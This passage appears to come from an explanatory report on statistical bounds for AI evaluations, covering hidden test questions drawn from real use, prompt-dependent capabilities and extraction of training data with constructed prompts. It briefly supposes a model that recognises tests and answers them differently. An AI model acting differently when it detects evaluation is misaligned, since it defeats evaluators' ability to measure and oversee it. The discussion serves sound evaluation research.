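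The same argument suggests that evaluators can remedy this by secretly drawing their test questions from real use, with nothing to mark them. The model then cannot distinguish test questions from others better than chance, so the 91.1 percent bound holds even for a model that would answer test questions differently if it could recognize them. Someone still has to grade the answers to real and possibly private questions, and the model's mistakes during the test affect real people. Evaluators also cannot test dangerous requests this way unless users make them.

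An accuracy bound also allows rare misbehaviour, because a harmful answer to one question in 10,000 has almost no effect on the average.

AI Quantified's call doesn't discuss models that recognise when they are being tested. Kitware's newly generated questions should prevent a model from succeeding by memorising a public benchmark, but the model might still recognise the questions as artificial. DARPA took up this problem more directly in AI Forge.

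### Capabilities that depend on the prompt

A model can fail at a task with one prompt and succeed with another that includes worked examples or tells it to reason in steps. A measured accuracy therefore applies only to the model with the prompt, tools and computing time allowed in the test. This matters little to someone who wants the capability, because they can use the same set-up and the lower bound still holds.

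Test results apply only to the kind of prompts tested, which is a large problem for someone who has to show that a capability is absent. If a model fails on all 1,000 requests for forbidden information, the 3/n bound limits its success rate to about 0.3 percent, but only for that kind of request. DARPA's call cites research in which simple, systematically constructed prompts extracted up to thousands of characters of training data at a time from language models. Ordinary questions would be very unlikely to reveal this ability.

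Evaluators can bound the accuracy with each of 1,000 prompts at once by replacing ln 20 in the formula with ln 20,000, which widens the margin for 1,000 questions from 3.9 to 7 points. The bound still holds if they pick the best of these prompts after seeing the results, but it doesn't cover prompts written later.

ICML's page for the Seoul workshop, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, lists Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute as a speaker. His team studies how results change when a model gets more computing time. Such measurements can show whether performance is still rising when a test ends, in which case the test probably underestimated the model, but they cannot rule out that a better prompt would improve the results.

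An information-theoretic ceiling on a model's performance can still hold when the prompt changes, provided the new prompt adds no information about the answer. Instructions alone won't help a model recover a meaning that the text doesn't determine. But if a user adds the missing facts or connects the model to a search engine, the ceiling must be recalculated. For a request such as how to break into a computer, the relevant information may already be in the training data, so this kind of theorem offers little protection.
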